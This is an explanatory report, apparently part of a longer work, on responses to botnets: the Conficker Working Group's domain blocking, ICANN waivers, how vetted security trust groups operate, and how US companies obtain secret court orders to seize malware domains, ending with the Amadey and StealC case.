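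An operator short of money could have registered just one name a day. Symantec's *W32.Downadup.C Pseudo-Random Domain Name Generation* (2009), which calls Conficker "Downadup", estimates that this would reach a third of the botnet within a month. If each machine has a 1% chance of looking up the registered name each day, the share reached after 30 days is a little lower, at 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. Both figures assume that every machine is online each day and that nobody takes the names down. If lookups were spread evenly over the day and defenders removed a name after six hours, it would reach only about 0.25% of the botnet instead of 1%.

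For variants A and B, a single domain name reached every machine that was online. Variant C's author accepted a much smaller reach per name in return for 200 times as many names. Symantec suggests the reason was that millions of PCs contacting one server on the same day could overload it. The peer-to-peer system made up for the smaller reach, because the first 1% of machines could pass an update on to the others.

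### The names missed in March

The group's known failures involved the older, shorter lists. Some machines upgraded to variant C on 5 March. More upgraded on 10 and 17 March, when the group mistakenly left two names unregistered. Elsewhere, the Rendon Group counts three missed names, and the third may explain the upgrades on 5 March. It attributes the misses mostly to human error, including mistakes in generating the lists.

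In all, nearly a million machines moved to variant C. So few domain names could affect so many machines because every copy of variant B tried the whole list several times a day. CAIDA, a San Diego research group that records traffic sent to unused internet addresses, counted 14 million of variant C's peer-to-peer messages in one hour on 18 March. SRI had noticed a surge on 17 March, the date of the last known mistake.

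On 19 March, a member wrote to the group, "We've lost the battle from a/b to c". This was too pessimistic, because most infected machines were still running variant A or B. The group went on to automate its checks, using software to test whether each name was blocked before the day the worm would use it. Registries received lists of names covering several months at a time.

### Control without a cure

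Newspapers and television had warned of a possible disaster on 1 April, but nothing happened. The Rendon Group reports that all the names were blocked. This seems to conflict with the refusals Piscitello describes, unless the working group dealt with those names in some other way. The lack of an incident doesn't prove that the blocking was complete, because the operator may not have tried to register anything. The Rendon Group thinks the worm's author did not seem to be trying very hard and may have been scared off by the attention.

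About a week later, the author used the peer-to-peer system to send variant C machines an update, variant E. It installed Waledac, which sends spam, and fake antivirus software that tries to frighten people into paying for it. Variant E removed itself on 3 May and left variant C running. Blocking domains did not prevent the update. The working group had stopped the author from controlling several million A and B machines, which depended on domains, but not the machines that had already moved to C.

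All but one of the members whom The Rendon Group interviewed called this a success or a qualified success. They were judging their own work, but some evidence supports them. The working group was still blocking Conficker's domain names more than a year after the Atlanta meeting, whereas FireEye had held Srizbi's for about two weeks. The Rendon Group also found no sign of new instructions to any variant after April 2009. Unlike FireEye, the working group did not have to pay retail prices for the names, although some registries complained about the staff time they spent on blocking them. A few country-code registries later said they would stop blocking names for variant C.

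The members judged the effort to clean infected computers much more harshly, and one called it an "absolute failure". The number of internet addresses showing variant C fell from over a million in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 in early December, but the number for A and B stayed at around six million. Microsoft had released a removal tool in January, but it did not reach people who never updated their computers, many of whom had unlicensed copies of Windows. Conficker also blocked the websites of security companies. One member used this to help detect the worm by making a web page of images from blocked sites, where missing images suggested an infection. Two large South Korean websites used a version of the page.

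The campaign also took people away from other work. One interviewee thought that Zeus, a program that steals bank logins, had grown so large partly because everyone was busy with Conficker. Another said there was "no chance" that the security community could have handled two threats of this size at once.

Wesson told Krebs that the effort would not be a success until Microsoft had paid the reward and the worm's authors were in jail. When The Rendon Group published its study in January 2011, nobody had publicly identified them. Piscitello concluded in mid-2009 that the collaboration had made botnet operators less comfortable but had not put them out of business.

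### What became of the emergency measures

ICANN turned its verbal waivers into a written procedure, the Expedited Registry Security Request, on 1 October 2009. Before or after acting against an urgent threat, a generic registry can fill in a web form asking to be excused from a particular term of its contract for as long as the incident lasts. According to ICANN's *Security Response Waiver (SRW) Requests for Registrars*, registrars have been able to apply since August 2021, when ICANN gave the procedure its present name, the Security Response Waiver.

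In a 2022 letter to registries, ICANN wrote that they had frequently used the procedure alongside police to disrupt botnets, some of which contained hundreds of thousands of devices. John Crain, who had helped with the Conficker response, said at an ICANN session in March 2026 that he didn't think ICANN had ever turned a request down. A waiver removes an obstacle to blocking domains but does not oblige a registry to block any.

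In 2010, ICANN proposed a permanent centre to coordinate responses to attacks on or through the domain name system, but the proposal failed. Crain said it had been ahead of its time. In 2021, registries and government representatives produced a joint guide to handling the domain names that malware generates. Botterman (2021), then chair of ICANN's board, welcomed the guide in a letter.

ICANN still grants the waiver to one registry at a time, and there are now more than a thousand domain endings. At the March 2026 session, Dennis Tan, speaking for the registries, proposed that ICANN coordinate the response to large threats and find a way to grant waivers to many registries together. He also wanted sinkholes to be a shared service rather than a business. In December 2025, ICANN's policy council had listed better coordination against DGAs as one of three priorities, but by March it had approved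 formal policy work only on the other two.

The contract duties on abuse that took effect in April 2024 go further than a waiver. In their first two years, ICANN opened nearly 530 investigations and resolved more than 480, according to NiceNIC's *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement*. The investigations contributed to action against more than 25,000 abusive domains. Variant C generated twice that number of names in a single day. This is only a rough comparison of scale, because most of ICANN's cases start with a complaint about a domain already in use, while pre-registration deals mainly with unregistered names.

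ICANN received 455 DNS abuse complaints about registries in 2025 and closed 427 before sending the registry a first inquiry, according to its annual figures. One led to a formal notice of breach. Cases against registrars provide more evidence of domains going offline. In its July 2026 figures, ICANN (2026) lists 23 cases that it closed because the registrar had suspended or deactivated a domain to stop DNS abuse.

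CADE's *ICANN updates data on DNS abuse enforcement* points out that a rise in cases would not necessarily mean stronger enforcement. The time that an abusive domain stays online would be a better measure. ICANN proposed using this measure in its *Proactive DNS Abuse Mitigation Enforcement Framework* (2026), under which it would select companies for review by their abuse record. It has not yet decided how large a reduction to aim for because it first needs a baseline.

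## How do vetted trust groups work, and where do they fail?

Many core members of the Conficker Working Group already knew each other when the worm appeared, largely through trust groups. These are closed groups of security and network staff who admit newcomers by vouching for them, share data and act on abuse together. One member told The Rendon Group that 80–90% of the people involved in the Conficker effort would also take part in other efforts against malware. Trust groups have no legal powers, but their members work for companies that can filter traffic, switch off a server or suspend a domain, and they can ask each other to do so.

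### Why a colleague gets a faster answer than a stranger

Suppose infected PCs in another country flood a bank's website with traffic. The bank's internet provider can discard the traffic when it arrives, but by then it may have filled the connection. The provider that serves the infected PCs can stop it sooner. If the bank's staff know nobody at that provider, they have to write to a public abuse address and wait.

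Whoever reads that message has to work out whether the report is accurate and whether the sender is honest. A false report could trick the provider into cutting off a paying customer. Even an accurate report takes staff time to handle, mostly for the benefit of somebody else's customers.

In a vetted trust group, members can act on a known colleague's request with little further proof. Schmidt (2014), in *Secrecy Versus Openness*, studied the responses to Conficker and to the 2007 attacks on Estonia's networks. One of his interviewees described NSP-SEC, a closed mailing list for staff at internet providers, where members had to be able to ask a competitor for a takedown and know that it would happen "without any further evidence or argument".

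One member, a network operator who signed as Joe (2003), told New Zealand colleagues that the list was "infinitely" more useful during an attack than approaching a distant provider "through the front door". Nobody seems to have published a comparison of response times, so the claim that members act within minutes rests on their own accounts.

Contracts between companies could not easily replace trust groups. Schmidt points out that an attack can come from almost any network, so a company might need agreements with tens of thousands of providers, response teams and software makers. Buying data during an attack would not work well either, because the victim would have to pay whatever the seller asked.

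Ashwin Mathew, who has studied security staff through interviews, fieldwork and surveys, also found that they rely heavily on personal trust. According to *Trust, Cooperation, and Learning in Information Security*, which summarises the research, the more sensitive the information, the more likely people are to share it only in small circles where everyone knows each other. Official bodies can help people form these relationships but cannot replace them.

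### Vouching and expulsion

Greene (2002) announced NSP-SEC in *NSP Security List* in September 2002, while working at the network equipment maker Cisco. Applicants had to work on security at an internet provider or similar company and have the authority to change its routers' settings or tell someone else to.

NSP-SEC's rules required at least two members to vouch for each applicant, one of them from a different employer. The moderators then sent the applicant's biography to the whole list, and members had 48 hours to raise concerns. If somebody complained about a member, the moderators removed anything that identified the complainant and gave the accused 72 hours to reply. A majority of moderators could expel a member. Because people change jobs, the moderators also picked members for re-vetting from time to time. Members picked in the same round could not approve each other.

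Ops-Trust, a larger group, built a web portal to manage its vouching, and the portal led to Trident, a free program for running trust groups. Trident's *Trust Group Member Activities* requires vouchers to confirm that they have met the candidate in person more than once, trust the candidate to take action, and share the candidate's "membership fate". If the group later expels the newcomer for a breach of trust, it may expel the voucher too. A practitioner quoted by Mathew in *Cooperation and Learning in Information Security* described the same risk and said it made them think twice before referring anyone.

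Schmidt describes how one young researcher got into a trust group. As a student, he joined a fairly open security chat channel and was invited to a more private one. When he asked for the source code of a criminal program, the others shut him out. So he set up a honeypot, a decoy computer that attracts malware, captured a sample, analyzed it and offered the results to the group. An established member mentored him for several months and then introduced him to others.

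The table compares the admission rules of five kinds of group. The details for FIRST, a worldwide forum of incident response teams, and for two European groups come from *Scalable and Accepted Methods for Trust Building in Operational Communities* (Ferette, 2014), a study for the EU's cybersecurity agency.

| Group | Members | Admission | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIRST | Mostly teams | Two member teams sponsor the applicant, and one usually visits | None; membership is for life |
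| TF-CSIRT (European response teams) | Mostly teams | Two accredited teams sponsor the applicant | Full members update their details every four months |
| EU FI-ISAC (European banks) | Individuals from banks, response teams and police | A neutral third party vets the applicant | Members sign a confidentiality agreement before each meeting |
| NSP-SEC | Individuals | Two members vouch | Moderators re-vet selected members |
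| Groups that use Trident | Individuals | Several members vouch and an administrator approves | Administrators can block members after a breach of trust |

### Rules for sharing and acting

Many groups label what they share with the Traffic Light Protocol, which FIRST maintains. Red information is only for the people who receive it directly. Recipients may share amber information with people in their own organisation and its clients who need to know it. They may share green information within the wider security community but not in public, and anyone may publish information marked clear. Nothing technical enforces the labels, so Trident's manual makes each recipient responsible for following them.

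NSP-SEC was stricter than amber. Members could not forward a message, even to colleagues in their own company, without asking the poster. Schmidt observes that a member might learn something that would help a colleague with a new product and still have to keep quiet. Ferette noticed a practical problem: members also had to act on what they read, which might mean telling somebody else. The list also did not encrypt its messages, whereas Trident encrypts each one separately for every recipient.

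Members also limit what a leak could reveal. Some post only a sample of their data and send the rest to people who can use it. For a criminal investigation, Trident's manual recommends a new group that includes only the affected organisations and closes when the case is over.

When a member reports an attack, the report lists the addresses that the traffic comes from. Each operator checks for those addresses in their own network and filters any traffic they find from them, so members don't need to log into each other's systems. A provider can normally do this under its contracts with its customers, so the group needs no authority of its own. Schmidt warns that members can still stray into legal grey areas, for example when they share data that privacy law protects.

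This approach suited Estonia in 2007 because most of the hostile traffic entered through a few large providers whose technical staff were part of the response. It works less well when the provider that needs to act has nobody in the group.

Members who only read can be removed. NSP-SEC treated silence as a sign that a member was not dealing with the information, though it accepted that law or company policy kept some people from posting. Peer pressure may also help with slower work. *Peer(ing) pressure* (2025) describes a campaign among network engineers that made real progress on a cybercrime problem more than thirty years old, in an industry where competition usually discourages fixing such problems.

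### Other bodies

Several organisations with more formal structures do related work. M3AAWG, the Messaging, Malware and Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group, is an industry association in which email providers, network operators and security companies agree on good practice. Member companies pay dues, and most meetings are closed to outsiders.

The National Cyber-Forensics and Training Alliance (NCFTA), a non-profit in Pittsburgh, brings company analysts and police together to work on cases. Tom Grasso, an FBI agent attached to the NCFTA, attended the Atlanta meeting on Conficker.

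Information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) each serve one sector, such as banking or health. REN-ISAC (2022), which serves research and education, promises members that they can describe their own security incidents without drawing unwanted attention to their institution. Health-ISAC has gone beyond sharing warnings by joining Microsoft as a co-plaintiff in lawsuits to seize malicious infrastructure.

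Volunteers founded the CTI League in March 2020 to protect hospitals during the Covid-19 pandemic. They warned hospitals about weaknesses in their networks and asked providers to take down criminal sites. The World Economic Forum's Cybercrime Atlas, launched in 2023, works more slowly. Analysts from participating companies map criminal groups from public information, and police can use the results in their investigations.

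During Conficker, ICANN struggled to find the right contacts at country-code registries. In 2015, a working group of those registries designed a mailing list for responding to incidents, according to the registries' policy body within ICANN (ccNSO, 2015).

### Shadowserver and its funding

The Shadowserver Foundation, which set up the Conficker group's mailing list, has paid staff and its own data centre. Shadowserver (2026) reports that it runs sinkholes for hundreds of botnets and scans every IPv4 (older-style) internet address many times a day to find infected or badly configured machines. It gives the results to network owners for free. In November 2026, it also began daily scans for exposed copies of 15 programs that use AI to carry out attacks, according to Shadowserver's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026).

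In early 2020, Shadowserver nearly lost all this when Cisco, which had paid most of its costs and housed its servers, withdrew its support. Shadowserver had to find new donors and move the servers within months. Since October 2022, its main source of money has been an alliance of paying partners, including Mastercard. Shadowserver's *News & Insights* also records a gift of $500,000 in March 2023 from Craig Newmark, the founder of craigslist. Senki's *CEO's Wake Up!*, published on Greene's website, argues that having many partners protects Shadowserver's independence. Having many partners should at least make losing any one of them less dangerous.

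Governments pay for some of Shadowserver's other work. Help Net Security's *How the Shadowserver Foundation helps network defenders with free intelligence feeds* cites British Foreign Office grants for training security teams around the world. In November 2026, Shadowserver announced that NATO had added it to a pool of organisations that can help partner countries improve their defences. The foundation describes itself as a neutral third party, a position that may become harder to maintain in countries that see NATO as an opponent.

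Grants for this kind of work are often small. On 2 December 2026, Afonso announced $3.85 million for 14 non-profits over two years (*Announcing the 2026 Common Good Cyber Fund Grantees*). That averages $137,500 a year for each, perhaps enough to employ one experienced engineer.

### How the Conficker group ran itself

The Rendon Group's study of the Conficker Working Group is the most detailed inside account of such a group. In a note posted by freed0 (2011), Rodney Joffe, the working group's chair, stressed that the findings were The Rendon Group's own. But core members helped write the recommendations, so the study largely reflects an insiders' view.

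The group made decisions by consensus. Its core was about a dozen people, mostly self-selected. T.J. Campana of Microsoft led them at first and Joffe, who worked for the registry company Neustar, took over later, but neither could give orders. "We couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do," one member said, because people would have quit. Members thought consensus kept rival companies in the group, since none felt overruled. But it also meant nobody could insist that a volunteer double-check a list of domains. Another member said that tasks lasting more than a few days "get lost".

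The mailing list began on 28 January 2009 with a few people, nearly all of whom knew each other. By late March it had at least 300, too many to make major decisions, and some members worried that the worm's author was reading it. In mid-March, the group split into six sub-groups: core management, malware analysis, domain registration, sinkhole data, clean-up of infected computers and public relations. Almost every interviewee approved of the split, and many wished it had come sooner. But the sub-groups did not always tell each other what they were doing, and even some leaders lost track of the whole effort.

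Many members had other full-time jobs and did this work at night and on weekends. When asked what they would tell themselves a year earlier, they most often said that they should have prepared for a longer campaign. One task involving the worm's encryption would have taken at least six months, and nobody started it because they didn't expect the group to last that long. Several interviewees wanted a small paid staff for the daily work, and none asked for more than five people.

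Sinkhole data caused disputes because a list of infected machines is valuable both to security companies selling clean-up services and to criminals choosing targets. The group therefore moved its data to Georgia Tech, which most members regarded as neutral, and agreed terms of access. Some companies still restricted the use of their data. China kept its own data, and attempts to share data between China and the United States led to conflict. Many members thought researchers had made too little use of the data.

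Contact with the US government was mainly through personal acquaintances. Staff from US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, did not join the mailing list until mid-March, about six weeks after the Atlanta meeting. Members complained that officials took information and gave little back. Some found their research copied word for word in classified briefings that did not name them. One member pointed out that analysts could mistake a copy of an early finding for independent confirmation of it.

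The US government contributed indirectly by funding SRI's analysis of the worm. Members disagreed about how much more it should have done. Several preferred that it play a supporting role because they thought US leadership would make cooperation with other countries more political.

### Who gets in

In 2010, the network engineer William Pitcock complained on a North American operators' mailing list that newcomers found it "next to impossible" to meet trusted people. Evron (2010), a security researcher, replied that getting connected and earning trust was simply a process, but that he had long argued for more public engagement. Schmidt found the same problem in the response to Conficker, where even highly respected malware analysts waited months for access, or never got it, because no member knew them.

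Exclusion can also reinforce itself. Newcomers need security skills to get in, but Mathew's research found that people learn the most advanced ones inside these same circles.

People who can't afford to travel to conferences find it harder to meet someone who can vouch for them in person more than once. The Rendon Group's list of 30 Conficker Working Group members includes one organisation from Latin America, Chile's registry, and none from Africa, although the working group needed help from more than 100 countries. Mathew recommends paying for travel and supporting local meetings. Greene (2025) advises newcomers to apply to FIRST's network security group or to take an active part in security sessions at North American operators' meetings, but the second suggestion will not help many engineers in poorer countries.

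However, members have a serious reason not to admit everyone, since people might share less information in a much larger group. Trident's manual cites two participants at a 2015 workshop who thought trust begins to fall at around 100 members. That is only an impression, and Ops-Trust has many times that number. But Ferette found that FIRST's members seldom put sensitive information on its large mailing lists because they didn't know who would read it.

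### Secrecy and appeals

Trust groups keep their work secret to avoid warning criminals and to protect the people involved from retaliation. Schmidt accepts the need for secrecy but thinks it creates a legitimacy problem, because the groups exercise authority around the world that no electorate gave them.

He gives some weight to one reply that members might make, that their employers own the networks and have contracts with the users. He rejects another, that a voluntary group owes the public nothing, because everyone who uses the internet now depends on these groups. He proposes bringing in people from civil society who are not technical specialists. He still prefers trust groups to secret state agencies, partly because members can leave and speak openly without risking a long prison sentence.

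Someone whose server or domain is taken offline has fewer protections than a trust group's members. NSP-SEC gave an accused member 72 hours to respond, but its published rules contain no procedure for outsiders. The owner of a blocked server can complain to the hosting company, but may never learn that a message on a closed list prompted the block.

The Rendon Group says the Conficker group's error rate in blocking websites was surprisingly low. It defends the blocking as essential but admits that some people might question the Conficker group's authority to do it without regulatory oversight. It does not give the number of mistakes, and counting complaints would miss owners of wrongly blocked sites who never found out whom to contact.

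### Dependence on a few people

NSP-SEC closed after more than 22 years because too few people were left to run it. In a message to the list on 10 January 2025, Greene explained that many members were retiring and the rest were too busy to act as administrators (quoted in Fraizer, 2025). But he thought most of the veterans had moved to more effective tools and groups, and that NSP-SEC had shown that competitors could trust each other enough to act together.

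The successors still have to recruit in much the same way. Schmidt argues that a trust group cannot easily grow as open projects such as Wikipedia do, by accepting small contributions from strangers, because it has to vet each newcomer. The Rendon Group warned in its 2011 study that threats were already growing faster than the number of vetted people who could deal with them.

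## How does a company get a secret court order to seize domains and servers?

Members of a trust group can only ask each other for help. When a registry insists on a court order, or a hosting company ignores every report, someone has to go to a judge. In the United States, a company can do this itself by suing the malware's operators, although it rarely expects them to appear in court.

### The injury and the legal claims

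To sue, a company must have suffered harm itself, which is not obvious when the malware is on its customers' computers. According to *How to Fight Foreign Hackers With Civil Litigation* (Dwyer, Peretti and Skahill, 2022), technology companies usually point to the cost of helping customers and strengthening defences, unauthorised use of their own servers or software, or damage to their reputation. A federal court in California accepted the cost argument when WhatsApp sued NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company. NSO's tools targeted WhatsApp's users, but WhatsApp had paid to upgrade its own system in response.

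Most suits combine several claims. The table shows the four main ones.

| Claim | What the law forbids | How a company applies it to malware |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Getting into or damaging computers without permission | The operators infected customers' computers, and the company spent money responding |
| Trademark law (the Lanham Act) | Using somebody's brand in a way that misleads people | The operators built fake login pages, or altered Windows while leaving Microsoft's name on it |
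| Trespass to chattels | Interfering with somebody else's movable property | The operators used the company's servers or software without permission |
| Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO) | Running an enterprise through a pattern of crimes | Developers, server managers and sellers worked together on repeated fraud or hacking |

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is mainly a criminal law, but anyone who suffers damage or loss can also sue under it. A company usually has to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year, which is easy if it employs a security team. Harm to reputation is probably the weakest kind of harm to claim under the Act, because in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Supreme Court read "damage" and "loss" as focusing on technological harm, such as corrupted files.

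Reputation counts for much more in trademark law. In the case against Necurs, a botnet that infected more than nine million computers, Microsoft argued that the malware changed Windows so deeply that it was no longer Microsoft's product, although it still carried Microsoft's name. The US District Court for the Eastern District of New York accepted this in *Microsoft Corp. v. John Does 1-2* (2021), finding that Necurs "transforms the Windows operating system into a counterfeit product". No defendant was there to dispute it. Trademark claims can also make an injunction easier to get. A company seeking one must show, among other things, that it will suffer irreparable harm, and since December 2020 US law has presumed such harm when a trademark owner is likely to win.

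RICO, a law written to fight organised crime, lets a company sue people who never touched a victim's computer. Google used it in 2025 against the operators of BadBox 2.0, a botnet of more than ten million Android devices. The *Preliminary Injunction Order* from the US District Court for the Southern District of New York describes four groups within one enterprise. One ran the command servers, another installed malware on devices before they were sold, and two made apps and games that loaded hidden advertisements. Google had to show that the groups shared a purpose and had committed a pattern of crimes, in this case hacking and wire fraud.

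Partners sometimes join as co-plaintiffs because they or their members have suffered a different injury. Microsoft brought Health-ISAC into its 2025 case against RaccoonO365, a service that sold phishing kits, because of the risk to hospitals, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*. A delayed surgery is presumably more persuasive evidence of harm to the public than Microsoft's repair costs. Other partners own rights that Microsoft doesn't have. Fortra, which sells the security-testing program Cobalt Strike, joined a 2023 case against people who used pirated copies of it. Health-ISAC joined that case too and was still working with Microsoft in October 2026, when they obtained an order against three phishing platforms, according to Greig (2026) in *Microsoft takes down 3 major phishing platforms used by Chinese cybercriminals*.

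### From evidence to a sealed complaint

Before filing, the company has to list the domains and servers it wants to seize and connect each one to the malware. Lawfare's *Cybercrime Disruption through Civil Litigation and Equitable Remedies*, which sets out Microsoft's approach, says that Microsoft's position in the global network gives it detailed information about the domains and addresses that control malware. If the malware uses a domain generation algorithm (DGA), the list can also include domains that the malware will generate later. If the operators sell their service to other criminals, an investigator can pose as a customer and make a test purchase, which can show what the product does, which domains it uses and where the payment goes.

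The company also needs victims in the court's district, since the court must have a reason to exercise power over people who are probably abroad. In the BadBox 2.0 case, Google showed that tens of thousands of infected devices were in the district. Because large botnets have victims nearly everywhere, a company can often choose its court. By 2022, the most popular was the Eastern District of Virginia, where Verisign has its headquarters. Dwyer and colleagues add that its judges had been particularly receptive to these suits.

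Investigators put their findings into sworn statements, and the company's lawyers file them with a complaint. If nobody knows the operators' names, the complaint calls them "John Does". The company asks the court to seal the case, which keeps it off the public record, and to grant a temporary restraining order (TRO) without telling the defendants. It may also ask for early discovery, which lets it demand records from others before the case has properly begun. Courts have given Microsoft six months to demand records from email services, registrars, hosting companies and payment firms to identify John Does.

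A company can still talk to the registries while its case is sealed. Before suing Phosphorus, a hacking group linked to Iran, Microsoft worked with every domain company named in the suit, according to its *New steps to protect customers from hacking* (2019). Those companies helped transfer the domains after the judge signed the order. A cooperative registry may still want an order, presumably because the order gives it a good answer to any customer who later complains of a broken contract.

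### What the judge has to decide

Rule 65(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets two conditions for a temporary restraining order (TRO) without notice to the other side. Sworn facts must clearly show that the applicant will suffer immediate and irreparable injury before the other side can be heard. The applicant's lawyer must also certify in writing any efforts to give notice and why notice should not be required. In a malware case, the reason is usually that operators who know about the suit can move to new servers and destroy evidence.

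A temporary restraining order (TRO) lasts at most 14 days. The judge can extend it once for up to another 14 days if there is good cause, and for longer only if the defendants agree. In the BadBox 2.0 case, the judge granted a TRO on 30 May 2025, extended it on 6 June and replaced it with a preliminary injunction on 27 June, 28 days after the first order. A defendant who hears about a TRO can ask the court to lift it after giving the applicant two days' notice.

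The judge applies the same four-part test to a TRO and a preliminary injunction. The BadBox 2.0 order shows how each part works:

- *Irreparable harm.* Money paid later must be unable to repair the harm. The judge found that the operators would probably ignore an order to pay damages, and that they could use the botnet for a large attack at any moment.
- *Likely success.* The company must probably be able to win its case. In New York, a serious question about the merits can be enough if the balance of hardships clearly favours the applicant, but the judge found that Google was likely to win on both its claims.
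- *Balance of hardships.* The judge compares the harm to each side. Google was losing money, and the defendants had no legitimate reason to go on spreading malware.
- *Public interest.* The operators were infecting new devices every day, and the public benefits when courts enforce laws against hacking.

Once a company has good evidence that a domain controls malware, the last two parts are easy to satisfy, because nobody has a right to run a botnet. The decision therefore depends mostly on the evidence that particular domains belong to the botnet. At the TRO stage only the applicant presents evidence, so an innocent business that shares a domain with the malware may not be heard. The digital-rights group EFF made this complaint about Microsoft's seizure of domains from No-IP, a company whose customers used its subdomains.

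A company may also have to explain why it can't solve the problem itself. In May 2026, Microsoft sued four John Does over Fox Tempest, a business that fraudulently obtained Microsoft certificates and sold them to criminals. The criminals used the certificates to make malware look like legitimate software. Microsoft had revoked more than 200 certificates in October 2025, but the business continued. According to internetcases' *Microsoft secures court order disrupting malware code-signing operation* (2026), the judge treated the fact that revocation hadn't stopped the business as a reason to seize the group's domain and preserve its rented machines.

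The applicant normally has to deposit security, which can compensate a defendant if the order turns out to be wrong. Google deposited $75,000 in the BadBox 2.0 case. That is a small sum for Google, and it would cover little of the loss if a seizure cut off a large legitimate business.

### Orders to companies accused of nothing

An ordinary injunction binds the defendants, their agents and anyone who knowingly helps them. Verisign does not fall into any of these groups just by listing a criminal's .com domain among more than a hundred million others. To order Verisign to act, courts use the All Writs Act, a law dating from 1789 that lets federal courts issue "all writs necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions". In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court held that a judge could use the Act to make an innocent telephone company help the FBI,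 as long as the help was necessary and the burden on the company was not unreasonable.

Registries bear a light burden, since they only have to change a few entries in a list. The BadBox 2.0 injunction gives them three business days, "or as soon as practicable", to "unlock and change the registrar of record" for each listed domain, so Google can control it through a registrar of its choice. If the domain's existing registrar won't help, the registry has five business days to make the change itself. The domains must then work as Google specifies, so it can point them at a sinkhole.

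The injunction is much less strict with hosting companies than with registries. It says what registries "shall" do, but only requests that hosts make their "best efforts" to block traffic, disable servers and preserve records that could identify the defendants. It also asks hosts not to warn the defendants or publicise the order until they have finished. If a host finds material on a listed domain that is unrelated to the botnet, the host should move it to a new domain and tell the owner how to contact Google's lawyer.

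Other judges have given hosts direct commands. In 2024, Microsoft won a final judgment against three men in Vietnam behind Storm-1152, a group that sold fraudulent Microsoft accounts. The *Order for Default Judgment and Permanent Injunction* from the US District Court for the Southern District of New York names two hosting companies and Cloudflare, and requires them to keep the group's servers disabled. This duty applies only to companies with a presence in the United States. One of the domains, hotmailbox.me, had Montenegro's country-code ending, but an American company, Identity Digital, ran the registry, and the judge ordered that company to act. A US court can therefore reach some country-code domains, depending on who operates the registry.

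Some orders freeze a domain instead of transferring it to the company that asked for it. In July 2021, Microsoft obtained a temporary restraining order against "homoglyph" domains, which imitate real names by swapping in similar-looking characters. The judge told registrars to put the domains on hold and block any changes or transfers until the domains expired, according to JURIST's *Microsoft obtains federal court order to disable malicious homoglyph domains* (2021).

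A court can order registries to block DGA names that nobody has registered yet, much as the Conficker Working Group arranged by consent. The Necurs judgment of September 2021 required registries to block a fixed list of computed names for 25 months and largely let them choose how. The registries had agreed to these terms, so the order seems to have combined consent with compulsion. Microsoft says it predicted and blocked more than six million names in the Necurs operation.

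### Notice, default and final judgment

Once the company controls the domains, the judge unseals the case and the company must notify the defendants. Papers mailed to a false address wouldn't reach them, so judges allow the company to serve them by email, using the addresses they gave when they registered domains or rented servers, and by publishing the papers on a website. In the Storm-1152 case, Microsoft emailed six addresses and posted the papers online. The final order also required the seized domains to show visitors a link to the papers for at least six months.

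The defendants then have a chance to oppose a preliminary injunction, which can last until the case ends. They usually have 21 days from service to answer the complaint. Most never answer, and the court clerk records that they are in default. The judge can then treat the facts in the complaint as admitted, give judgment for the company, and make the injunction permanent.

This last stage can be slow, but the earlier injunction remains in force in the meantime. In the Necurs case, the TRO came on 5 March 2020 and the preliminary injunction on 31 March, but the judge didn't grant final judgment until 20 September 2021, and then on only five of Microsoft's claims. Microsoft sued Thallium, a North Korean hacking group, in December 2019 and won by default about 16 months later (US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, *Order*, 2021).

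A default judgment is weak evidence that every allegation is true. The Storm-1152 judgment contains pages of findings against the defendants, but the judge signed a draft with the word "proposed" crossed out in its title. Applicants normally write such drafts. Judges can refuse or change them, as the partial judgment on Necurs suggests, but no opponent is there to point out mistakes.

Defendants who appear can get a default set aside. In Google's case against Glupteba, the clerk recorded a default on 8 February 2022, but the two named defendants then argued that Google had not served them properly and that the court had no power over them. SDNY Blog, which follows the New York federal court, reports that the judge set aside this first default but later entered judgment against them.

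### Amadey and StealC

Microsoft's case against Amadey and StealC in June 2026 went through its early stages in less than a month. StealC steals passwords and other sensitive data. Amadey is a loader, a program that gets onto a computer first and then installs other malware, including StealC. Criminals can rent either one. In the first two weeks of May 2026, Microsoft linked the two to more than 140,000 infected computers.

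Microsoft had been studying Amadey with several security companies, while Europol and European police were investigating StealC. When they compared their data, they found the two programs relied on the same infrastructure. Microsoft's *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* credits AI tools, including its own Copilot, with speeding up this work. It says investigators asked questions about the malware's code in ordinary English and got answers in minutes that would otherwise have taken hours or days. Microsoft is describing its own product here, and its claim covers analysis of the malware rather than the whole investigation.

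Different developers wrote Amadey and StealC, so Microsoft would previously have brought two cases. This time, it used RICO to treat both as part of one conspiracy and sued five John Does in federal court in Miami. The dates in the table come mainly from the court papers listed in Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026), and the date of the joint operation comes from Shadowserver's *StealC Historical Bot Infection Special Report*.

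| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 10 June | Microsoft files a sealed complaint and asks for secrecy, early discovery and permission to serve papers electronically |
| 11 June | The judge grants these requests and issues a TRO |
| 15–19 June | Police and companies dismantle key parts of the Amadey and StealC infrastructure, along with that of other malware |
| 23 June | Microsoft asks the judge to unseal the case and modify the TRO |
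| 24 June | Microsoft announces the unsealed case and publishes its notice to the defendants |
| 25 June | The judge issues a modified TRO |
| 7 July | The judge grants a preliminary injunction |

The judge took one day to issue the TRO, and the case stayed secret for two weeks. Without an extension, the TRO would have expired on 25 June, the day it was modified, so the modification probably extended it too. The preliminary injunction came 26 days after the first order, within the 28 days that Rule 65(b) normally allows.

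According to its notice, Microsoft wanted the registries and registrars to "transfer these Internet domains to Microsoft's control and/or disable access" to them. The registries and registrars also had to stop anyone from changing the domains without a court order, and to isolate and preserve associated material.

Microsoft reports that it disrupted over 200 command servers, which its *StealC and Amadey* (2026) describes more precisely as over 200 domains and internet addresses. Microsoft moved to shut these down through court orders, seizures, registrations and notices to providers, so some providers may have acted on a notice alone. By the day of the announcement, Microsoft had identified more than 18,000 victims' computers and cut them off from the criminals.

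The conspiracy claim is the most original part of the case and perhaps the most open to challenge. A RICO conspiracy requires people to agree to further a criminal enterprise. Microsoft itself says the people behind such tools may never deal with each other directly, even though their tools work together. A defence lawyer could argue that renting the same servers does not make two businesses partners. Microsoft could reply that the infrastructure was built for crime and that each business knew its product was useful to the other's customers. Nobody seems to have made the defence argument to the judge, since Microsoft's list of court papers includes none from a defendant.

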